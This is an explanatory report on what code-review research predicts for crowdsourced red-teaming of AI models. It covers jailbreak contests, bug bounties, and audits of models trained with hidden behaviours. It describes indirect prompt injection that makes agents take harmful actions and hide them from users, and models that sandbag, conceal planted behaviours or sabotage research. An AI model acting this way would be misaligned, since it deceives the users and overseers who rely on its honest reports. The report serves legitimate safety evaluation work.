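# What Code Review Research Predicts for Crowdsourced Red-Teaming of AI Models

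## What is being compared?

Crowdsourced red-teaming means inviting many outsiders to try to make an AI system behave in ways its developer forbids, so that the developer can find and act on the failures. Companies do this through prize contests and standing offers to pay for reports. The practice has been used at scale for only a few years.

Code review is an older practice in software engineering that roughly resembles red-teaming. Since the 1970s, programmers have read one another's code in an organised way to look for defects, and researchers have measured how many defects one reader finds, how many more a second reader adds, and how this changes as readers tire. If red-teaming a model is enough like reviewing code, those measurements should make it possible to forecast the results of red-teaming contests and bounties.

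### How programmers review code

The classical form of code review is the inspection, a planned reading of code or a design document to find defects. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the procedure used at IBM and recommends a team of four: the designer, the coder, a tester, and a moderator who runs the process and preferably comes from another project. After a short overview, each member prepares alone, studying the documents with checklists of common errors. The team then meets, and one member, usually the coder, talks through the design, covering every piece of logic at least once, while the others look for errors. The moderator records each error's type and severity, but the team does not spend the meeting looking for solutions. Afterwards, the author fixes the errors and the moderator checks that none remains open. If the fixes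 change more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) divides inspection into three steps: preparation, collection (the meeting) and repair. Researchers have disagreed about whether reviewers find more defects in preparation or in the meeting. Fagan thought reviewers found far fewer errors alone than in the meeting, but later studies reviewed in the paper suggest the opposite. Humphrey estimated that about 25% of defects are first found in the meeting, and Votta, after studying 50 design inspections, put the figure at about 5%. Some defects are also lost at the meeting because reviewers never report problems they noticed in preparation. A red-teaming contest has no collection meeting, but this difference matters less if reviewers find most defects while reading alone.

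Most companies have since moved to a lighter process called modern code review. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Modern Code Review* as informal, done through a software tool without meetings, and limited to one change at a time. The author uploads a change, colleagues comment on particular lines when they have time, and the author revises until everyone is satisfied or the author drops the change. At Google, where developers were making more than 20,000 changes each working day, a change usually had one reviewer.

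Modern code review also has a different purpose from inspection. An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly to force developers to write code that others could understand. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers' comments are mostly style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent, and Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that reviews at Microsoft mostly do not catch deep logic errors. Detection rates from modern review therefore come from people who were only partly looking for defects, whereas red-teamers look for little else. The inspection studies are a better match for red-teaming, even though they are older.

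AI tools now write much of the code and are changing how it is reviewed. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) report that reviewers with AI assistance raise more minor issues but no additional serious ones. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that picks out low-risk changes and replaces their human reader with automated checks. The classical measurements come from people reading code that other people wrote, so they bear on crowds as evidence about people.

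### How outsiders test AI models

Red-teaming has no agreed definition. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises and found that they differed in purpose, participants and criteria for success. A US executive order defined the term broadly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This report uses it more narrowly, to mean deliberately trying to make an AI system behave in ways its developer has ruled out. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole set of forbidden requests.

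In an **open red-teaming contest**, an organiser lists forbidden behaviours, lets anyone attack one or more models for a few weeks, and pays prizes for successful attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that drew 464 people and about 272,000 attempts. It ran on the Arena, a platform belonging to the security company Gray Swan, and tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while doing a job for someone else. Each of the 41 scenarios specified the agent's task, where the entrant could hide text, and the harmful action to bring about. Entrants could test attacks and see the agent's responses as often as they liked before asking for a verdict. In most scenarios, a program then checked whether the agent had taken the harmful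 action, and a second automated judge scored whether the agent's reply hid this from the user. The organisers also disguised the models' names so that entrants would not all attack the same one.

The "crowd" in red-teaming contests is less of a cross-section of the public than the word suggests. The contests are offering more prize money and demanding more skill. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* on a new contest with $300,000 in prizes, Gray Swan's largest. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a knack for tricking chatbots. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes considerably more technical skill, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

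A **bug bounty** is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. The company decides what is in scope, and its staff triage the reports, deciding which are valid, new and serious enough to act on. OpenAI opened a public bounty in March (*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, 2026). A report that an attacker's text can hijack an agent qualifies only if the behaviour recurs at least 50% of the time, and ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI covers some of those jailbreaks in private programmes, which exclude many people who might find flaws. In July it raised its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards to $50,000, but entrants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (*OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (Anthropic, 2025) describes another private bounty, which was by invitation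 only so that staff could answer submissions promptly.

**Distributed behavioural review** means many people reading or using a model's outputs and reporting behaviour that looks wrong, whether or not they are trying to attack the model. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest organised examples, which are public testing exercises. In one, open to any adult living in the United States, 457 people enrolled to test three systems. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. In another, which a Singapore government agency helped to run, participants looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. Organisers recruited widely because a developer's own testers may share blind spots and may not recognise a harm that users elsewhere would see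 at once. Participants were still trying to provoke failures, so they are imperfect stand-ins for ordinary users who come across one by accident.

### Which parts correspond

The red-teamer takes the place of the reviewer, and an unwanted behaviour takes the place of a defect. Fagan's definition of an error fits unwanted behaviours because it covered any condition that prevents a program from achieving "previously specified results", and a contest's list of forbidden behaviours serves as that specification. Judges and triage staff take over the clerical half of the collection meeting, which is discarding false alarms and merging reports of the same problem.

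Developers mainly repair a model by retraining it to resist an attack or by putting a filter around it that blocks dangerous inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first version of the company's filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then ran a bounty to see whether people could still get through, much as Fagan's team would reinspect heavily reworked code. The comparison is loose because correcting a faulty line can remove a defect completely, while a filter of this kind makes failure rarer.

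### Three ways to score the same exercise

Reviewers of code and organisers of contests keep score differently, and it is easy to mistake one score for another.

The detection rate is the share of the defects present that a reviewer or team finds. It is hard to measure because, as Porter and colleagues observe, nobody ever knows exactly how many defects a piece of code contains. Researchers can follow the code through testing and use and count the defects that turn up later. Fagan's figure of 82% for a program at the insurer Aetna comes from such a count. Inspections found 38 of the 46 errors per thousand statements known after six months of use. Researchers can also use capture-recapture, which estimates the total from the overlap between independent reviewers' finds. Porter and colleagues tried it and gave up, partly because their inspectors often found no defects in common. In experiments,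 researchers can use seeded defects, which they have planted or already know about.

Contest organisers usually report the attack success rate, which is successful attacks divided by attempts. They can also report behaviour coverage, which is the share of the tested forbidden behaviours that at least one participant elicited.

Suppose a contest tests one model on ten forbidden behaviours. Entrants make 1,000 attempts, and 40 succeed, producing six of the ten behaviours. Suppose also that the model has 20 distinct weaknesses and that the 40 successes exploit only three of them, though nobody could know this in practice.

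| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 40 of 1,000 attempts | 4% |
| Behaviour coverage | 6 of 10 behaviours | 60% |
| Detection rate | 3 of 20 weaknesses | 15% |

The model looks fairly safe by the success rate and rather unsafe by coverage, while the detection rate shows that the crowd has missed most of its weaknesses. The measures also move independently. If one entrant now sends 500 lightly reworded copies of a working attack and all of them succeed, the success rate jumps to 36%, although nobody has learned anything new. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their data, but that leaves reworded copies in. If another entrant then finds a universal jailbreak through a fourth weakness, coverage rises to 100% but the detection rate rises only to 20%.

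Real contests show similar gaps. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a competition with ten challenges and a practice area where entrants could experiment before submitting. In the practice area, 7.7% of prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2% of the prompts entrants chose to submit. Entrants solved nine challenges within days and never solved the tenth, so coverage was 90% if each challenge counts as one behaviour. The detection rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many distinct weaknesses there were to find.

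### What code review research predicts

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997), an essay on how volunteers built the Linux operating system, makes the best-known claim about crowds and defects, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The claim is a conjecture. Raymond's abstract calls it a "proposition", and he counted no bugs and estimated no detection rate. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, he argues that if the claim were false, a system as complex as Linux, with so many people changing it, would have collapsed under undiscovered bugs.

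Raymond proposed a reasonable mechanism. Each new user stresses the program in a slightly different way, so a larger crowd is more likely to include somebody who finds a given bug obvious. Raymond added that duplicated effort almost never seemed to be a problem in the Linux world. The Melbourne lawyer is a good example of this mechanism. But it depends on newcomers differing from the people already there, and it doesn't predict how many people are enough.

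The measurements of code review suggest three more modest predictions, which contest and bounty data can test:

1. **One person finds a minority of what is there.** A single red-teamer, however capable, should miss most of the weaknesses that a large group would find. Since the true total is unknown, a test has to compare one person's finds with everyone's combined, and that flatters the individual whenever the whole group has missed something.

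2. **Each extra person adds less than the last.** Later arrivals increasingly find what others have already reported. If every reader caught a random 30 of 100 defects, the first would contribute 30, the second 21 new ones on average and the third about 15. Raymond could still be right about where this process ends, provided that every defect is visible to someone. To test the prediction one has to count distinct weaknesses, because a steady flow of successful attacks may be the same discovery over and over.

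3. **Performance falls with time on task.** Fagan observed that a team's ability to detect errors tends to dwindle after two hours and to recover after a spell of different work, and advised at most two sessions of two hours a day. Contest entrants set their own hours, so among them fatigue may show up as people giving up rather than as people overlooking things.

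## What share of defects does one reviewer find?

The best-known figures on code review are for teams, so they give only an upper limit for one person. In *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) collected most of the detection rates published by then, so that companies could compare their own inspections with them. The rates ranged from 19% to 70% for code inspections and from 25% to 84% for design inspections. Briand and colleagues took 57% as the most likely value for both.

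Ordinary practice was probably worse than this. Briand and colleagues expected their data to come from companies that had some success with inspections, since those are the ones that publish. The figures also overstate the share of defects that reviewers found, because they count only defects known after testing or early use and leave out those nobody ever noticed. In one experiment on the list, with 59 highly experienced professionals, inspections found only 38% of defects on average. The lowest figure, 19%, is a special case because it counts only defects that testing could also have caught.

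### Individual readers and planted flaws

Researchers measure the share of defects one reviewer finds by giving many people the same code with known flaws and counting how many each person finds. Edmundson and colleagues did this in 2013, hiring 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common kinds. None of the developers found all seven, but that result alone doesn't rule out that some found six.

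Two later experiments measured how often reviewers find particular flaws. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 volunteers, most of them working developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Each person's copy contained one of two vulnerabilities, both caused by the program not checking what a user had typed. One allowed SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into an ordinary input field. The other let a user profit by entering a negative number where only a positive one made sense. The volunteers did not know that the study was about security. Of the 80 who had the SQL injection, 52 found it (65%), compared with 14 of the 66 who had the negative-number flaw (21%).

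SQL injection and the unchecked number have the same cause and the same kind of repair. But SQL injection is a standard textbook example, and the reasons people gave most often for catching it were that it is common, that it is easy to notice, and that they had seen it before. The unchecked number has no famous attack, so a reader has to think of one before the line looks wrong.

In the second experiment, reported in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people reviewed 160 lines of code that registered users for a web service. Every copy contained the same two flaws. The code wrote users' unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it scrambled stored passwords with an outdated method that attackers can break. Overall, 37% of participants found the first flaw and 53% found the second.

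Those two percentages pool four groups that received different instructions. Three of the groups were told to look for security problems, so the percentages don't measure how often a typical developer would notice the flaws unprompted. Of the 33 people in the fourth group, who were only asked to review the code, one (3%) found the password in the log and seven (21%) found the outdated scrambling. Neither flaw was obscure, since two security engineers who tried the task beforehand spotted both.

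The one uninstructed reviewer who noticed the log worked at a bank, and explained that the bank emails its staff warnings about this kind of leak. The bug was shallow to one person in 33 because of where that person happened to work, which is a small-scale example of Raymond's mechanism.

Uninstructed reviewers detected these four flaws at rates of 3%, 21%, 21% and 65%. The prediction that one person finds a minority of flaws holds for all but the last, which is the one everybody learns about. The rates may also be somewhat too high, because the participants were volunteers and most of those who opened the 2022 experiment never finished it. Those who dropped out would perhaps have found less.

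### Experience is a poor guide

There is little evidence that experienced developers are better reviewers. Edmundson and colleagues found that more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, years of professional programming made no significant difference, but how often a person had reviewed code in the past year did, as did a habit of thinking about vulnerabilities while writing code. In the 2022 experiment, years of experience made no significant difference either, but the same habit helped with the password log, as did spending longer on the review.

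With about 150 people in each experiment, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience. Still, the results suggest that recent practice with the specific kind of flaw matters more than a long career. If that carries over to models, seniority is the wrong criterion for selecting red-teamers, and a lawyer's success on Gray Swan's platform is less surprising than it seems.

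### What raises the rate

Telling reviewers what to look for takes the least effort of any intervention researchers have tried, and it has the largest effect. In 2021, Braz and colleagues told participants after the first review that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. In 2022, they gave the instruction to separate groups from the start. The table compares reviewers who were told nothing about security with those who were. For 2021, the right-hand column counts everyone who found the flaw on either look, and for 2022, it counts only the group that received the instruction without a checklist.

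| Planted flaw | Security not mentioned | Told to look for security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked number (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Password in a log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated scrambling (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

The 2021 rows are weaker evidence because participants got a second look as well as a warning, and no group got the second look alone. The 2022 comparison does not have this problem. Braz and colleagues say the instruction made detection eight times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio. The uninstructed group found 12% of the flaws and the instructed group found 54%, more than four times the rate, which is still a very large effect for one sentence of guidance.

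Instruction helped reviewers least with the unchecked number, which 45 of 66 never found even after the warning. Eight of them said they had mistaken an ordinary programming bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability. That mistake gave them a reason to stop looking.

Reviewers apparently need an explicit instruction to consider security. *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code* reports a preregistered experiment in which researchers primed 124 freelance developers to think of themselves in one of three roles before reviewing code. The priming did not significantly change the reviews, and the developers still paid only intermittent attention to security.

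The evidence that **checklists** help reviewers find more defects is weak, despite their popularity. Two of the groups in the 2022 experiment received a security checklist in addition to the instruction. One list had 22 items. The other had seven, all relevant to the code. Both included items that pointed to the planted flaws. The groups with checklists found 51% and 57% of the flaws, and the group with only the instruction found 54%. The differences were not significant. The earlier studies that Braz and colleagues review had mixed results. In one experiment, students with a checklist found more issues and raised half as many false alarms. Another experiment with students found no significant difference, and neither did two studies of requirements documents, which set out what a program should do.

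*An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) offers some reasons. Checklists tend to be long and to give little guidance on how to answer each question. More importantly for red-teaming, people usually compile them from defects they have seen before, so a reader who follows the list may miss a whole class of defect that nobody has recorded.

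Their alternative is **perspective-based reading**, in which each reviewer examines the document from the viewpoint of someone who will use it, such as a tester or a maintainer. The reviewer also has to produce something while reading, such as test cases or a diagram of which parts of the code call which others, and might then answer questions about it. This forces the reviewer to work through the code, whereas a checklist lets them skim it.

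In three studies by Laitenberger and colleagues with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, two-person teams that read from assigned perspectives found more distinct defects than teams with checklists, and spent less effort on each defect. The internal replications make this result more reliable than most in this field. However, the studies measured what each pair found together, so we can't tell whether each reader found more defects or the two overlapped less because they were doing different jobs.

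The benefits of related techniques have been hard to replicate. In defect-based reading, each reviewer looks for one class of defect. Laitenberger and colleagues cite experiments with students and with professionals in which it beat checklists and unguided reading, and two further student experiments that failed to confirm the advantage. A meta-analysis of all five favoured the technique, but with a wide margin of uncertainty. In a test of a third technique, which gave reviewers questions about a system's inputs, files and outputs, the unguided readers found more defects on average, although differences in experience made that comparison less reliable. The evidence that it helps to tell reviewers what to look for is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular method of finding it.

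### Searching a model for a planted flaw

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model by training it to have a hidden behaviour, then ask auditors to find it. These audits are the nearest equivalent to a seeded-defect experiment, but an auditor may see only the model's replies to questions, whereas a code reviewer can read the entire program. This difference affects every result below.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran one such exercise with people, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging is when a model hides its capabilities during a test. One team trained five models. Two underperformed on purpose, and three were honest decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell which was which. They could read transcripts, question the models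 and examine their internal activity. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three decoys, so they classified one of the five models correctly.

The team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. They found the sandbagger they had missed when its scores jumped after training on a single correct answer, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. A game with one team and five models can't establish a detection rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, and the trainers were trying hard to win. Even so, a skilled group did worse than chance over several weeks' worth of work. False accusations were as much of a problem as the missed sandbagger, and code reviewers face them too.

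Most recent audits use AI agents as the auditors, which allows many more trials. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, investigated each model 16 times. It offered ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best additional tool, which used a second model to write varied probes, raised this to 58%.

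Detection rates varied as widely between behaviours as they did between the password log and SQL injection. With chat access alone, the agent identified an animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool that stages whole conversations with a model, it identified the deference in 41 runs but the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37. On average, the agent did slightly worse with Petri than without it. Each search method suited certain flaws, much as each reviewer's background does.

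*How to train your model organism* reports a similar pattern among models with planted biases in clinical settings. Its auditing agent found racial bias most often, then gender bias, and age bias least often. When the agent was limited to conversation, it did best with models that tended to mention the bias in their written reasoning.

The share of problems an auditor finds also depends heavily on how much it can see. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tests whether an AI auditor can tell harmful fine-tuning, meaning extra training intended to corrupt a model, from the harmless kind. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless cases, the auditor caught 1.4% of the harmful ones by questioning the models alone, 23.1% by looking at the training data alone, and 56.2% with every tool available. More access did not always help, since one combination with nearly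 all the tools caught only 4.2%. Entrants in a public contest can usually only question the model, so their position is closer to that of someone testing a finished program than someone reading its code.

Even reading everything may not solve the problem. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) gives auditors the record of a complete research project and has them judge whether it contains deliberate sabotage. As the title indicates, they found this hard.

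People can still add something to an automated search. Anthropic planted three saboteur models in a rehearsal of its pre-release audit. Its automated auditor surfaced one of them. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading a selection of the transcripts that the auditor had produced and scored as most concerning. Three models are too few to estimate a rate, but the division of labour resembles an inspection in which one reviewer marks a suspicious passage and another recognises what is wrong with it.

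All these rates depend on the auditor's ability, and the Haiku agent was far from the most capable one available by late 2026. The rates are more useful for showing how much the difficulty of finding a flaw varies than for predicting what the best auditors will find.

### Telling red-teamers where to look

Contest entrants resemble the instructed groups in the code experiments because the organiser gives them a list of forbidden behaviours, so the wording of that list could affect what they find.

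Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, examined the instructions used in 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. These ranged from requests for any bad behaviour to requests that named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. The researchers took five real sets of instructions, all written for people, and wrote nine versions of each, covering three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker followed the resulting 45 versions against five models, which gave about 20,800 usable attempts. Because no people took part, the results show how instructions steer an AI red-teamer but only suggest how they might steer a human one.

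More detail about the target did not reliably raise the attack success rate. The rate was 18.3% when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a subtype, and 17.3% when they named a specific harm within it. The rise from 16.1% to 17.3% came entirely from psychological harms. For physical harms and harms to people's autonomy, success fell as the target became more specific, in some cases because naming a severe harm outright made the model refuse.

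Instructions that included examples had a higher success rate than those that didn't (21.7% against 14.4%), while instructions that defined harm explicitly had a lower one (15.1% against 18.7%). Both comparisons are shaky because the examples and definitions were part of the five original texts, which also differed in other ways that may explain the results.

Feffer and colleagues also found that the kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of a successful attack nearly as much as the choice of model did. Changing the harm typically changed the odds by a factor of 1.24, and changing the model by 1.31. They conclude that an exercise's designers largely decide in advance which risks it covers. That seems right, although part of the 1.24 must arise because models are better protected against some harms than others, however the instructions are worded.

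A similar experiment found that a short description of a test can give AI auditors most of the benefit of seeing records from it. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to probe coding agents for three kinds of misbehaviour, including reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. When auditors received records of how the target model had behaved on a related test, reward-hacking scores rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Most of the increase remained when the researchers supplied only the summary of the test, with no records. The auditors seem to have gained mainly from a clearer idea of what to look for, as the code reviewers did. But the benefit disappeared when the researchers framed reward hacking differently, and there was no consistent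 effect on the other two behaviours.

The most developed attempt to direct human red-teamers is Google's STAR method. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) designed it to keep people from crowding around familiar or easy attacks. They generated a separate assignment for each conversation, specifying which rule to try to make the model break, how aggressive to be, and what sort of use to imitate, such as looking up information. For rules about hate speech and stereotypes, the assignment also named the demographic group to target. The red-teamer chose the topic. The exercise produced 8,360 conversations.

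Within the area they covered, the assignments spread attacks fairly evenly across combinations of race and gender, as intended, except where the organisers could not recruit enough people from a group. Nobody had planted any flaws, so STAR can't show whether directed red-teamers find a larger share of a model's weaknesses.

The claim that STAR also covered a broad range of themes is less well supported. Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples of conversations from four sources into 20 themes. The sources were STAR, an earlier Anthropic exercise, a public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference, and conversations in which ordinary users had flagged a model's behaviour as undesirable. They judged from a visual map of the results that STAR's coverage was comparatively broad and unclustered. By their counts, however, the STAR sample was more concentrated than Anthropic's or DEF CON's. Its three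 most common themes made up 56% of the conversations, compared with 52% for Anthropic and 43% for DEF CON. STAR's three were bias concerning gender, racism, and medical topics, all of which participants had been assigned to cover.

About 44% of the user-flagged conversations fell under two themes, one covering advice and recommendations and the other software and image analysis. Together, those themes made up less than 2% of each of the three red-teaming samples. The comparison is a little unfair to the red-teamers, since users may flag an answer merely for being unhelpful, and STAR set out to study social harms. Even so, organised red-teamers rarely tested the topics where users most often reported trouble, which is a good reason to collect reports from ordinary users alongside any contest.

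For a contest, the code experiments suggest starting with the right-hand column of the table for behaviours on the organiser's list. A single entrant might find roughly a third to four-fifths of the weaknesses that an attentive person could recognise, and a smaller share if the entrant can only converse with the model or the weakness resembles nothing familiar. The left-hand column is a better guide for behaviours the organiser did not think to list. In that column, one reader in 33 found a perfectly visible flaw.

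## How much does each extra reviewer add?

If one reviewer finds 30% of the defects in some code, four reviewers of the same ability could together find anywhere from 30%, if they all notice the same defects, to 100%, if their findings rarely overlap. The value of an extra reviewer therefore depends on overlap. The usual way to predict overlap is to assume that each reviewer has a fixed, independent chance of finding each defect.

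### The basic formula

Suppose every reviewer has the same probability p of finding a given defect, and one reviewer's success has no bearing on another's. A single reviewer misses the defect with probability 1 − p. Two reviewers both miss it with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds it is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

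If the same p applies to every defect, the formula also gives the average share of defects that the group finds. With p = 0.3, that share is 30% for one reviewer, 76% for four and 94% for eight. Each added reviewer finds, on average, 30% of the defects the others missed, so 13 reviewers would find 99% of them all. If this were accurate, Raymond's claim about eyeballs would hold for quite small crowds.

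Reviewers are not equally good, but that hardly matters here. *The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections* (Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) gives a version of the formula that assigns each reviewer their own p and multiplies together their chances of missing the defect. Two reviewers who find 50% and 10% of defects would together find 55%, slightly more than the 51% found by two who each find 30%. Differences between defects affect the result much more than differences between reviewers.

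### Why hard defects slow a crowd down

Suppose half the defects are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 55% chance of finding each easy defect and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. A single reviewer still finds 30% of the defects on average, but a group finds far fewer than it would if each reviewer had a 30% chance of finding each defect.

| Reviewers | All defects at p = 0.3 | Half at 0.55, half at 0.05 |
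|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 57% |
| 8 | 94% | 67% |
| 16 | over 99% | 78% |
| 32 | over 99% | 90% |

The first few reviewers find most of the easy defects. After four reviewers, about 95% of the remaining defects are hard ones, and the fifth has only a small chance of finding each one. The fifth reviewer therefore adds about three new defects per hundred in the mixed case, compared with about seven in the uniform case.

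The number of new defects a reviewer finds is also a poor guide to how many remain. The ninth reviewer adds about 1.7 defects per hundred in both cases, but the first eight missed six per hundred in the uniform case and 33 in the mixed one.

The flaws planted in the experiments by Braz and colleagues were at least this uneven. Among reviewers who weren't told to look for security flaws, 3% found the password in the log and 65% found the SQL injection. At those rates, four reviewers would almost certainly find the SQL injection but would have only a 12% chance of finding the password. A 90% chance of finding the password would take 75 reviewers, or four if they were told to look for security flaws. The figure of 75 is very rough because only one of 33 reviewers found the password, but a sentence of guidance could clearly help as much as dozens of extra reviewers.

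### Shared blind spots

The mixed case still assumes that reviewers succeed or fail independently. A 5% chance of finding a defect can mean that everybody has a slight chance of noticing it, or that one person in 20 spots it at once and the other 19 never will. The second is closer to what happened with the bank employee who recognised the password leak. Both situations produce the same results if the organiser recruits at random from the whole population. But if the organiser recruits 50 people from a company where nobody has had the relevant training, they will never find the defect, and recruiting more of their colleagues won't help.

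Security may be a common blind spot of this kind. In *SeRe*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to search 373,824 code review comments from popular open-source projects and found 6,732 about security, or 1.8%. They attribute the low number partly to reviewers' lack of expertise and partly to the low priority reviewers give security. The classifier will have missed some comments, and much of the code may have had no security problems to mention. But if most reviewers aren't looking for security problems, adding more of them will help less than the formula predicts.

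An experiment by Schneider, Martin and Tsai, described by Boodoo and colleagues, allows a rough measurement of the loss. It tested **N-fold inspection**, in which several teams inspect the same document separately and one moderator merges their lists. The researchers divided 27 graduate students into nine teams of three. The average team found 35% of the defects in a set of software requirements, and all nine together found 78%.

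More teams clearly helped, since the combined list was more than twice as long as a typical team's. But nine independent teams, each finding 35%, should have found 98% together. By the formula, only about three and a half teams would be needed to reach 78%, so more than half of the extra effort went into repeating what others had found. We can't tell from the figures whether the cause was uneven difficulty or blind spots the students shared.

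### The experiment at Lucent

Professionals benefited even less from larger teams in the best-known experiment on the subject. Porter and colleagues studied 88 inspections over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, on a project to build a compiler for a telephone switching system. For each new piece of code, they randomly chose whether one, two or four reviewers would inspect it, and drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. They also varied whether one or two teams inspected the code, and whether the author had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team started.

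The paper's abstract reports that these variations had no significant overall effect on the number of defects found per thousand lines, but the results differed by team size. In inspections with one session, two reviewers did better than one, while four did no better than two. The researchers had agreed with the participating developers to stop using any arrangement that proved ineffective, and they dropped the single reviewer in a single session after seven inspections. Two people working in separate sessions did as well as a pair in one session, and two pairs in separate sessions did as well as a team of four.

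Going from two reviewers to four should have raised the share of defects found from 51% to 76%, according to the basic formula with p = 0.3. Porter and colleagues checked the records of each stage to find out why this gain was missing. Reviewers preparing alone found as many defects each in teams of four as in pairs, and teammates rarely reported the same defect in either case. The larger teams should therefore have arrived at the meeting with about twice as many defects as the pairs.

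The meeting seems to have cancelled the larger teams' advantage. Teams of four dismissed a larger share of the issues their members had reported than pairs did, and found no more new defects in discussion. Porter and colleagues suspected that the larger teams were dismissing real defects. Boodoo and colleagues point out that most of the reported issues were not true defects, so the larger teams may only have been better at discarding false alarms. Triage staff in a red-teaming contest could reject valid reports in the same way.

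The experiment may also have been too small to detect the benefit of a larger team. It included 26 single-session inspections by pairs and 13 by teams of four. Porter and colleagues simulated the experiment beforehand and concluded that as few as five inspections of each type could reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the detection rate. But they assumed the code would contain 53 to 107 defects per thousand lines, and the real inspections found a median of only 12. An inspection typically covered about 300 lines and so found about four defects, few enough that chance could easily hide a real difference.

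### Which reviewers mattered

The results varied so much that the researchers looked for other causes. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) built a statistical model of the same 88 inspections. Together, the length of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to and the presence of two particular reviewers explained about half of the variation in the number of defects found. With these factors in the model, team size made no significant difference (p = 0.6, where p now means the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by chance). The presence of one person, called Reviewer F in the paper, accounted for 13 times as much variation as team size.

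Porter and colleagues concluded that companies should choose reviewers well and improve how they read, rather than keep rearranging teams. That is sensible advice for a company that knows who its best reviewers are. However, the model may understate the value of larger teams, because it holds the presence of Reviewer F constant and a larger team is more likely to include F. If an organiser picks at random from 11 people, the chance of getting F is 9% with one reviewer and 36% with four.

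Organisers of public contests don't know in advance who their reviewer F will be. They can't tell that a Melbourne lawyer will outperform everybody else, so they have to let in many people to find the few who perform best. The Lucent results suggest that inviting those few back would then be worth more than another round of open recruitment, at least for the kinds of flaws they are good at finding.

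### When another reviewer is worth the cost

Boodoo and colleagues argue that a larger team will find more defects on average as long as each new reviewer has any chance of finding something the others missed, so it is a mistake to look for the team size that finds the most. If an experiment reports no difference between two team sizes, either it was too small to detect one or the gain was lost somewhere else, such as in a meeting.

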